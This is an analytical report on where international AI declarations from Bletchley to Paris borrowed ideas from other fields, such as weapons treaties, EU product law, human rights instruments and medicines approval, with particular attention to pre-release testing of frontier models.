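# Precedents from Other Fields in International AI Declarations, from Bletchley to Paris

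## The texts compared and how to recognise a borrowed idea

Between October 2023 and February 2025, governments agreed several international texts on how to manage artificial intelligence. One came from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, which had started a "Hiroshima AI Process" under Japan's presidency. Most of the others came from a series of summits, held first by Britain at Bletchley Park, then by South Korea in Seoul and France in Paris. Meanwhile, the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, was negotiating a treaty.

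Pilots, pharmacists and weapons inspectors would recognise much of what these texts contain. A precedent is an existing treaty, institution or regulatory practice in another field that people use as a model for AI. People cite many precedents in the debate on AI rules, but it is hard to tell whether a particular clause came from one because diplomats rarely cite their sources.

### The texts in order of date

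The earliest text is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, of 30 October 2023. It sets out eleven actions for developers, including testing for risks, publishing reports on what a model can do, and marking AI-generated content. The G7 governments offered it as "voluntary guidance" for developers to follow while governments worked out more lasting rules.

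Two days later 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed the text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The declaration mainly concerns the safety of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. It uses soft verbs such as "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". The only dated item is the hope of meeting again in 2024.

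A smaller group met at Bletchley Park on 2 November to discuss testing. The UK government released the chair's statement from this meeting, the host's account of what those present had recognised, as *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten countries, not including China, as well as the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A second chair's statement from the same day, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), covers a scientific report that all the countries at the summit had agreed to support.

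At the next summit, leaders issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published. The governments that joined it are exactly those that joined the testing statement. The leaders annexed a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science and took note of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen AI companies promised that same day to set thresholds for unacceptable risk.

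Ministers from a wider group of countries met on 22 May 2024 and agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its list of countries omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which were on the original Bletchley list, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. China's absence matters most for the comparison because China never agreed to the more detailed wording on testing and dangerous capabilities.

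The Council of Europe opened its convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The last text is the statement France presented at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. It focuses more on sustainability and access to AI than on frontier risk. Some sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, supported it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

| Text | Date | Who agreed it | Addressed to | Legal force |
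|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | The G7 | Organisations that develop advanced AI | None: voluntary guidance |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Governments, with encouragement to developers | None: political declaration |
| Bletchley safety-testing statement | 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, as recorded by the UK chair | The same governments and companies | None: chair's statement |
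| Seoul Declaration, with Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Governments and their AI safety institutes | None: political declaration |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | The companies themselves | None: voluntary promises |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Governments and developers | None: political declaration |
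| Council of Europe convention | Opened 5 September 2024 | 20 states and the EU had signed by June 2026 | States and the EU, as parties | Binding on those that ratify, once in force |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | Some sixty countries and organisations, without the US and the UK | Governments and others working on AI | None: political declaration |

The AI safety institutes in the table are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and research their safety. The UK launched the first at Bletchley.

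### The one treaty, and what it leaves out

Only the convention can be legally binding. It requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). This duty covers a system's whole life, from design to decommissioning. A party must apply the convention to its own public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it can either apply the convention's main chapters directly or take "other appropriate measures".

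Parties to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* have already made different choices. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main chapters to private companies, while Ukraine opted for other measures. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act, adopted in 2024.

Article 3 then narrows the treaty's scope considerably. Matters of national defence fall outside it. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The parties still have a limited duty to exchange information, "as appropriate", about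 risks that have arisen in research.

These exclusions matter for any comparison with medicines or aircraft, because the decisive checks in those fields happen during development, before release. Governments at Bletchley and Seoul likewise talked mostly about dangerous capabilities that testers might find in a model before release, and about national security. The binding text is therefore weakest on these subjects, where the non-binding texts have the most to offer.

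The convention is also not yet in force. Signing a treaty signals an intention, and only ratification makes a state a party. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth. So far only the EU has ratified. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that members consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and the EU ratified on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

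The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately. Unless new countries sign, those three must come from fifteen European signatories, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Andorra and San Marino. The other five signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, the Dutch treaty database's change log for the convention, has no entry after 29 June 2026, when Albania's signature was added. On that record, the treaty is not in force in December 2026. A fifth ratification in September or later would bring it into force in 2027 at the earliest.

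Readers may see a much higher count of signatories. In January 2025, Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy and took part in the drafting, put the number at 37 in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) because he counted the EU's signature as 27. The Council of Europe counts it as one, so its total reached 21 with Albania's signature.

### The older fields

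Most of the comparisons come from six fields. In nuclear safeguards, states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. Weapons treaties ban or limit a whole class of arms, with an inspectorate for chemical weapons but not for biological weapons. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft design before airlines may carry passengers in it, and investigators study accidents so that the whole industry can fix the fault. A regulator must examine the trial results and approve a new medicine before a drug company may sell it. Product safety law is usually lighter, since makers check many goods themselves and authorities step in after sale if something is wrong. In climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has researchers review the published evidence every few years, without telling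 governments what policy to adopt.

Aviation rules, medicines rules, scientific panels and inspectorates place different demands on different people, though people often treat "regulate AI like aircraft" and "regulate AI like medicines" as the same request, or a scientific panel as a mild form of inspectorate. A drug regulator can refuse a product, for example, but the IPCC has no power to refuse anything. A comparison with one of these fields therefore has to rest on how the rule works, and not just on a shared mood of caution.

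### Three grades of evidence

The best evidence that a text borrowed an idea is a citation of the source. A precedent that the text itself cites is a named precedent. For example, in paragraph 1.3 of their statement, the ministers at the AI Seoul Summit discussed AI models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, then affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons from non-state groups.

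Even so, a citation does not always show that an idea was borrowed. The ministers were reminding states of their existing duties, not proposing an AI inspectorate modelled on the one for chemical weapons.

Documented borrowing is the next grade down. The text does not cite the other field, but its drafters, hosts or proposers stated the origin on the record. The Council of Europe's convention contains both a named precedent and a documented borrowing. Rotenberg wrote that it builds on the organisation's earlier work on data protection and on cybercrime. The preamble cites the 1981 data protection treaty, which makes that treaty a named precedent. It does not mention the cybercrime treaty, so the evidence for that link is Rotenberg's statement. He is a good witness because he sat on both committees that prepared the text. But he traces no particular article to the cybercrime treaty, so his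 statement is evidence about the convention as a whole and not about any one clause.

Every other case is a resemblance, meaning that the idea is like a rule in another field but there is no known record of borrowing. Some of the most striking likenesses are of this kind. For example, somebody at Bletchley suggested that governments might presume models dangerous until proved safe, which is close to how medicines approval works, but the British record of the suggestion does not mention medicines.

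Resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing because people can arrive at the same rule independently. Anyone faced with a possibly dangerous product is likely to think of testing it first, whether or not they have read aviation law. The texts also borrow from each other. The Seoul Declaration expresses leaders' continued support for putting the Hiroshima code into practice, so a phrase in it may come directly from that code rather than from another field.

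### A worked example: "placement on the market"

The phrase "placement on the market", which appears three times in the G7's Hiroshima code, is a good test. Action 1 calls on developers to identify and reduce risks before and throughout "deployment and placement on the market", and its explanation calls for testing before both. Action 2 concerns weaknesses and misuse found "after deployment including placement on the market".

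A European product lawyer would read this phrase as very nearly a term of art, though to most readers it is a slightly stiff way of referring to a release. In EU law, "placing on the market" means supplying a product on the Union market for the first time. By then the maker must have checked the product against the legal requirements and prepared its technical documentation. If the product does not meet those requirements, the authorities can order it off the market. The AI Act, which EU institutions were still negotiating in October 2023, applies the same term to AI.

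The phrase plausibly came from there. The EU takes part in the G7, so people who used the term every day were in a position to add it to the draft. Elsewhere, the code also calls for "technical documentation" and "instructions for use", both standard requirements in EU product law.

But these are also ordinary expressions, and engineers write technical documentation whether or not they sell in Europe. The drafters were also rather careless about placement on the market. In action 1 it is a separate event from deployment, while in action 2 it is one kind of deployment. The AI Act distinguishes a "provider", who places a system on the market, from a "deployer", who uses it. A lawyer who borrowed the term with its legal meaning would probably have kept that distinction, but several delegations editing one sentence could easily have blurred it.

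A negotiating draft in which "placement on the market" first appears in an EU proposal would show that the drafters borrowed the phrase. So would a statement from someone who was in the negotiations, or a definition in the code that refers to EU law. Successive drafts could help even if they don't show who proposed each change, for example if "placement on the market" and "instructions for use" were added in the same revision. Without such evidence, the phrase counts as a resemblance, though a fairly strong one.

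If such a draft were found, it would prove that the Hiroshima code borrowed wording from EU product law, but the code still lacks that law's enforcement. A company that ignores its duties under EU product law can lose the right to sell, whereas one that ignores the code faces no legal penalty under it.

By contrast, the EU's declaration on the Council of Europe convention, as reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database, names the AI Act as the means of applying the treaty to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems. The Act is the source of that phrase and also provides the enforcement.

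### Why the chair's summaries matter

Ideas that never got into an agreed text pose a different difficulty, because they leave no wording to compare. For example, the Bletchley Declaration contains no licensing clause. Governments may have considered licensing and rejected it, or the subject may never have come up, and the declaration alone doesn't show which.

The British hosts published two sets of notes on the roundtables, one for 1 November and one for 2 November, both titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). They marked both as the work of the summit's chair, not as UK policy. They also published an overall account, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants had discussed, including proof of safety before deployment and a legal footing for voluntary commitments. The notes from the first day mention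 a possible pause in some kinds of development. They also include the remark that AI researchers have "a lot to learn from safety engineering", one of the few explicit references to another field at the summit.

None of these proposals became a commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, but the record shows that they were raised. Participants also agreed to return to the list at the summits in Korea and France, so it is fair to look for its items in the later texts and to treat their absence as a finding.

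The summaries still need to be read with care. About 150 people attended, from companies, universities and campaign groups as well as governments, and the UK government mostly attributed ideas to "participants" or to nobody. A proposal on the list may therefore have come from a head of government or from a professor. The overall summary also mixes its account of the discussion with the UK's own priorities. The roundtable notes are a little better in this respect, since their points were reviewed with each session's chair, and the chairs included a Canadian minister and a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

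The notes also have gaps. In the first day's notes, the description of the sixth roundtable includes licensing as a topic for discussion, but none of the points below mention it, so whatever participants said about it is lost.

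## Treaties and rules that the texts cite by name

These texts rarely name precedents from other fields. Only three of the eight main texts from October 2023 to September 2024 (counting the Seoul Statement of Intent separately) cite any outside treaty, resolution or other formal standard. Those three cite fourteen in total, of which eleven concern human rights, personal data or business conduct and three concern weapons. None concerns nuclear power, aircraft, medicines or climate change.

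This count leaves out documents about AI itself, such as the OECD AI Principles, general phrases such as "international human rights law", and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which are aims and not rules.

| Text | Subjects from other fields | Outside instruments cited |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; climate; health; human rights | UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights; OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises |
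| Bletchley Declaration | Biotechnology; climate; health; human rights | None |
| Bletchley safety-testing statement | None | None |
| Seoul Declaration | Human rights | None |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | None | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | None | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Chemical and biological weapons; climate; health; human rights | Chemical Weapons Convention; Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention; Security Council Resolution 1540 |
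| Council of Europe convention | Health; environment; human rights | Nine human rights and data protection instruments |

The texts do not mention aviation regulation, medicines regulation, the International Atomic Energy Agency or the IPCC. The UK government's Bletchley testing statement would have been a natural place to mention how other industries test dangerous products, but it refers only to "any established international standards". The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) does not mention testing in other industries either.

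The texts mention climate and health several times, but mostly as problems that AI might help solve. The Bletchley Declaration, for instance, includes climate in a list of good uses for AI, along with food security and clean energy. The 2025 Paris statement mentions the International Energy Agency as a partner for work on AI's energy use, not as a model for regulating AI.

### The weapons instruments in Seoul

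Paragraph 1.3 of the ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit, which cites the three weapons instruments alongside human rights law, begins by stating that assessing a frontier model may involve "defining and measuring" the capabilities that could pose severe risks. The ministers give the example of a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons.

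The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its parties to develop, make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Each party must declare and destroy any stocks and make the banned acts a crime for people under its jurisdiction. It must also open declared chemical plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Many chemicals used to make these weapons also have peaceful uses, so whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose and quantity.

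The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, similarly bans holding germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Parties must prevent such activities on their territory, but no inspection body checks that they do. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, mainly because it feared that terrorists and smugglers would get hold of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, including those outside the two conventions. States must not support non-state actors who seek these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against such attempts and against assisting or financing them. They must also guard related materials and control their export. A Council committee collects reports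 from states on what they have done.

The resolution's wider reach mattered in Seoul because Israel, which was on the ministers' list, had signed the chemical convention without ratifying it and had never joined the biological one. The ministers promised to act "in accordance with each state's obligations", which allowed each country to keep to the treaties it had accepted. No record shows whether they added those words with Israel in mind.

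The paragraph's description of the threat probably draws partly on Resolution 1540. The ministers use the term "non-state actors", which is central to the resolution but appears in neither convention. They also mention the weapons' "means of delivery", which in the resolution means missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry them. The resolution is the most likely source because the ministers use both terms in one sentence and cite it in the next. Either term could still have come from elsewhere, since the Hiroshima code mentions non-state actors and the biological convention mentions means of delivery. From the resolution's list of acts, the ministers kept development, acquisition and use but dropped possession, transport and transfer, perhaps because a model could help less with those.

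### Why nuclear weapons are missing

The ministers also left out any mention of nuclear weapons, although Resolution 1540 covers them. The omission is odd because the Hiroshima code had included nuclear risks less than seven months earlier, and all seven G7 governments agreed to the ministerial statement.

One possible reason is diplomatic, since India and Israel were both on the ministers' list and neither belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty on nuclear weapons. But the ministers could have mentioned nuclear terrorism without citing that treaty, and both countries already had duties concerning nuclear terrorism under Resolution 1540.

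The omission seems more likely to have a technical reason. The paragraph concerns help that a model could give to a small group, and a small group seeking a nuclear bomb mainly lacks enriched uranium or plutonium, which no model can supply. Information is a larger part of the difficulty with biological and chemical weapons. This reason is inferred from the subject, and no drafter is on record as giving it. The resolution's nuclear duties still apply legally despite the omission.

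### What the citation does in law

As a reminder of weapons rules that states already had to follow, the citation creates no duties about models.

Those rules do apply when somebody uses AI. A person who makes nerve agent with a chatbot's help breaks the same law as one who learned from a textbook. A company that knowingly supplied a model for that purpose could also break the national laws against assistance that Resolution 1540 requires. But a developer that releases a general-purpose model without intending that use is not obviously assisting anyone in the legal sense. None of the three instruments requires a state to test models or stop a release.

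Resolution 1540 might apply to models more directly. The "related materials" that states must control include technology on their own control lists that could help someone design or make the weapons. If a government put a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on such a list for that reason, the resolution would arguably require it to secure them and control their export, though the ministers did not propose this.

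The ministers drew on weapons law to identify a harm, not to find a method for controlling AI. This was a sensible choice for an international text because governments had long agreed that nobody should have these weapons. The British hosts put little emphasis on the legal detail. The UK government's press release on the statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, cites the two conventions but leaves out Resolution 1540, the instrument most concerned with non-state actors.

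According to the same release, China took part in that day's discussions on AI safety but did not agree to the statement. Its objection was probably not to the weapons instruments, since China is a party to both conventions and voted for Resolution 1540.

The commitments that sixteen companies made the day before contain a vaguer reference. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls for companies' risk thresholds to align with "relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". It does not name the agreements, but the weapons conventions are obvious candidates. If those are included, China's Zhipu.ai, one of the sixteen, accepted a link to the conventions, although its government had not endorsed such a link in the ministerial statement.

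### The origin of the Hiroshima risk list

The Hiroshima code's reference to "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" almost certainly came directly from another document about AI, though it could easily be mistaken for a borrowing from arms control.

In July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy campaign group EPIC. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

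The first commitment was to red-teaming, or attacking one's own model to find its faults. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists five areas that deserve particular attention. Three months later the G7 listed seven, starting with the same five in the same order.

| Risk | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological" risks, including lower barriers to making or using weapons | Adds nuclear risks and "non-state actors" |
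| Cyber | Help with finding and exploiting weaknesses, with a reminder that this can also serve defence | Adds "offensive" and changes "aid" to "enable" |
| Tools | Effects of system interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Moves these under health and safety; adds interference with critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Models making copies of themselves | Adds models training other models |
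| Society | Bias and discrimination | Adds risks to individuals and communities, and breaches of law, including on privacy |
| Democracy | Not listed | Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation |
| Chain reactions | Not listed | One event whose effects could spread to a whole city, field of activity or community |

The cyber entries are the clearest evidence, because they share a run of 27 words. Both include the fairly specific reminder that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". In the weapons entry, the American text has "development, design, acquisition, or use", while the G7 version is missing the comma in "design acquisition", a slip that suggests somebody was editing an existing text.

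The copying extends well beyond the risk list. Each of the eight American commitments has a counterpart among the code's eleven actions. The three additions are risk management policies, technical standards, and safeguards for data and intellectual property. Under both texts, developers should also guard against insider threats with protections like those for their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The comparison is with commercial secrets, although readers familiar with nuclear security might see that field's influence in the words "insider threat".

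The White House had announced in July that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*, an unsigned article written in the voice of the US government, goes further and says that the United States "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the G7 process. It is uncertain whether the article is official, so the matching wording is better evidence than the article's claim.

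Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, found that the code "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members". The American list may have drawn on earlier testing by the companies, but that source would also come from the AI field.

The G7's drafters borrowed from another field when they turned the looser American list into "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a standard category that soldiers and emergency planners have long used. They used "chain reaction" in its everyday sense of one failure setting off others, though the phrase may bring reactors to mind in a list that mentions nuclear risks.

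Later drafters kept copying earlier texts. The preamble to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments repeats all eight White House promises, in their original order, as "current best practices". Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, part of the law's introductory reasoning, reproduces much of the Hiroshima list and attributes the concerns to "international approaches". Wording from a voluntary American promise thus reached the recitals of a binding European law within about a year.

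### Rules for business conduct

The Hiroshima code cites two precedents for how companies should behave, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Under the code, states "must" obey human rights law, while private activities "should" be in line with frameworks such as these two.

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles in 2011. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Companies should carry out "due diligence", which means finding out what harm they might cause or contribute to, preventing or reducing it, and reporting what they have done. The principles are not a treaty and have no enforcement body.

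The OECD Guidelines, first agreed in 1976, contain similar recommendations from governments to companies and come with a complaints procedure. Each participating government must set up a national contact point, an office that hears complaints about companies and offers mediation. The office cannot fine anyone, but it can publish its findings. All the G7 countries take part, so someone harmed by a multinational AI developer may already be able to complain to one of these offices. The Hiroshima code does not mention this procedure, and its own plan for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" was still only a commitment to develop proposals.

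These two sets of rules are a closer precedent for the code than aviation or medicines law. Like the code, they ask companies to look for harm and reduce it without first getting a regulator's permission. The code's call to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks" closely resembles due diligence, although the wording could also have come from general risk management. The link is clearer in paragraph 1.1 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which encourages those developing and deploying AI to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". "Adverse impacts" and "remedy" are standard terms in the Guiding Principles, but the ministers did not cite the principles, so this counts only as a resemblance.

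### The convention and existing rights

The preamble to the Council of Europe convention cites nine instruments, the most of any of the texts. Four are general human rights instruments: the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights and the two UN covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The others are the 1961 and 1996 versions of the European Social Charter, the UN conventions on the rights of the child (1989) and of persons with disabilities (2006), and the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention. The preamble cites no weapons treaties, which is unsurprising because the convention does not cover national defence.

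A preamble helps courts and governments interpret a treaty but imposes no duties by itself. Whether these citations matter therefore depends on whether the articles that follow extend existing law or argue by analogy. Extending the law means saying that an existing right still applies when AI is involved. An argument by analogy would be that, because governments certify aircraft, they should set up something similar for AI.

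The convention mostly extends existing law. Article 4 requires measures to keep AI activities consistent with human rights obligations "as enshrined in applicable international law" and in domestic law. Article 11 relies partly on existing privacy and data protection rules to protect people's data. Article 21 bars reading the convention as a limit on rights that people already have. For example, a ban on discrimination in an agency's benefit decisions still applies when software makes those decisions instead of staff.

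The convention's effect therefore varies with what each party has already accepted. The United States has signed the AI convention but has never ratified the UN conventions on children's rights and disability, and ratifying the AI convention would not bind it to either. Article 14 likewise requires remedies for human rights violations only "to the extent remedies are required" by a party's international obligations, and they must be consistent with its domestic legal system.

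Some provisions go beyond restating old rights. Article 14 also requires parties to take measures so that people affected by certain AI systems get enough information to contest decisions the system made or "substantially informed". Article 15 requires parties to seek to ensure that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. Most older human rights treaties have no such rules, because their drafters were not thinking about automated decisions.

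The 1981 data protection convention is the exception, and the best candidate for a real model. It was a working treaty on an earlier computer technology, from the same organisation as the AI convention. It gave people the right to find out whether an organisation held a computer file on them, to see the data and to have errors corrected. A 2018 protocol added a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing when its results affect them, and a right not to be subject to a significant decision made purely by machine without having their views considered. The AI convention's rules on contesting decisions follow the same approach but do not depend on personal data, so they could also help someone judged on neighbourhood statistics, for example. Both conventions are open to countries outside Europe and leave each party to put the principles into national law.

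## Testing before release

These texts mention testing more often than any other safety measure. Testing a model before release means examining it for dangerous capabilities or faults. Even an alarming result gives nobody the power to refuse the release. Certification goes further, in that an authorised body formally finds that a product meets a set standard. People easily confuse the two because older industries usually combine them.

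### What a medicines regulator adds to a test

A regulator turned down one drug even though it had passed its trials. Lykos Therapeutics, an American company, wanted to sell MDMA as part of a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. It ran two trials with nearly 200 people in total. The company decided in advance that each trial's endpoint, the result that would determine whether the treatment had worked, would be the change in a standard score of symptom severity after about 18 weeks. In both trials, patients who took MDMA improved more on this score than those who took a placebo.

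Lykos then had to send its data to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges drugs against a legal standard of safety and effectiveness. In August 2024 the FDA refused approval and asked for another trial. One of its concerns was that most patients could tell whether they had taken MDMA, which might have affected how they said they felt afterwards. Without approval, Lykos could not sell the treatment, even if it disagreed with the decision.

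The company did its own testing, as drug companies usually do. The FDA's power came from seeing the full data and being able to refuse approval. The table compares each AI text with medicines approval on the same points.

| Text | Who tests | Against what standard | Who sees the result | Who can stop a release under the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines approval, for comparison | The drug company, under rules on trials | An endpoint fixed in advance, then a legal standard | The regulator, in full | The regulator |
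| Hiroshima code | Developers and independent outsiders | No "unreasonable risks" | The public, through developers' reports | Only the developer |
| Bletchley Declaration | Developers | None | Unspecified | Only the developer |
| Bletchley safety-testing statement | Developers and external evaluators | Shared standards "in due course" | Governments, if sharing is safe | Only the developer |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | External evaluators, for models that could pose severe risks | Guidelines still to come | Unspecified | Only the developer |
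| Council of Europe convention | Each party decides | Each party decides | Each party decides | Each party decides |
| Paris statement | No mention of testing | None | Unspecified | Only the developer |

These clauses resemble medicines regulation, but no drafter is on record as having taken them from it. The Hiroshima wording comes largely from the White House commitments on red-teaming.

### From "several checkpoints" to silence

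The G7's Hiroshima code has the fullest description of testing. Action 1 calls on developers to use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", in secure environments and at "several checkpoints" over a system's life, particularly before release. It also asks them to keep track of the data and decisions that went into the system, to support the testers.

Under the code, testing should help ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", which is a loose standard. American laws on consumer products and chemicals use nearly the same phrase, but agencies and courts have spent decades working out which risks are unreasonable under those laws. The code leaves that judgment to each developer. Under action 3, developers should publish the results of red-teaming that they did to judge a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". This fitness is the closest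 thing in the code to a pass mark, and the developer both sets the mark and decides whether the model has reached it.

The Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published two days later, is much less detailed. It states that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, "including through systems for safety testing". It does not specify when developers should test or whether outsiders should run any of the tests. But it contains the only wording on testing in any of these texts that China accepted.

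The smaller meeting on 2 November went further. According to the chair's statement, published by the UK government, governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models from their own countries, both before and after release. Under this wording, a government could run the evaluation itself, hire a firm, or accept an outside tester chosen by the developer. Developers would still devise and run their own tests.

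The statement also divides the work between countries. The developer's home country sees to the evaluation and plans to share the outcome with countries where the model will be deployed, if it can do so safely. Aviation works similarly. The maker's home authority certifies a new aircraft design, and other countries' authorities often accept its finding after some checks. But aviation authorities certify designs against a known standard, whereas governments receiving AI test results in 2023 would have had no agreed way of interpreting them, because the participants promised only to develop shared standards "in due course".

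Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said of AI companies that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, a press release from the end of the summit. In medicines, the company runs the tests and the regulator judges the results. The Bletchley statement added governments as a second tester but appointed nobody to judge the results. Some of the guests seem to have noticed this gap. In the same release, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability", and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, wanted "widely accepted testing procedures and standards".

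Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit used similar but weaker wording. In paragraph 1.2 they recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models from their countries, where those models could pose severe risks. Promoting evaluations is less demanding than ensuring that they happen. The ministers also left out the words "before and after", so they no longer asked for testing before release.

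The most likely reason is that the group had grown to include countries such as India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The original group's leaders had acknowledged the testing statement only the day before, in the Statement of Intent that the UK government published, so they had not obviously changed their minds.

The ministers' list of things to consider in assessing a model includes its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, as well as what it can do. In paragraph 1.6 they planned to share evaluation datasets and "collaborate in establishing safety testing guidelines", and they recognised that testing methods need to account for different languages and cultures.

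Only the Council of Europe's convention words testing as an obligation. Under Article 16(2)(g), each party must have measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" of AI systems before first use and again "when they are significantly modified". Other fields have similar rules for modified products. A drug company needs fresh approval for important changes to a medicine, and EU product law treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Retesting after modification suits AI well because developers revise their models often.

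"Where appropriate" lets each party decide which systems need a test, and the article does not specify who runs the test or what counts as passing. Article 26 requires independent bodies to oversee compliance with the treaty, but they need not approve any product. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the treaty's exemption for research on systems not yet available for use. The most natural reading is that a party can leave a developer's research alone but must, where appropriate, require a test before the system is released. Even then, the test covers only risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party could treat a test of hacking ability as a matter of national security and leave it out.

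The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris no longer mentions testing or evaluation. The word "audit" appears once, between transparency and computing power in a list of things that a new public-interest AI initiative will support. The signatories did "note the voluntary commitments launched" at the two earlier summits, which is one of the weakest ways to acknowledge a commitment in a diplomatic text.

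### The institutes and their network

Testing continued because governments had by then set up bodies to run it. The first milestone set at Bletchley for the UK's AI Safety Institute was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said the UK institute would work "in lockstep" with a new American one. Germany's government was more reserved and said it was "interestedly taking notice".

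Both institutes later changed their names and narrowed their missions. Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It was to concentrate on threats such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not on freedom of speech or bias, although the Hiroshima code lists bias and discrimination among the risks to test for. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would still test models under voluntary agreements with companies, especially for cyber and weapons risks. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and resist what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Both bodies kept testing for dangerous capabilities, which security officials probably found easier to defend than the rest of the work.

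The international network that leaders had promised in Seoul also no longer has "safety" in its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy joined the Seoul promise but are not separate members of the network. Kenya is a member, although it was not part of that promise.

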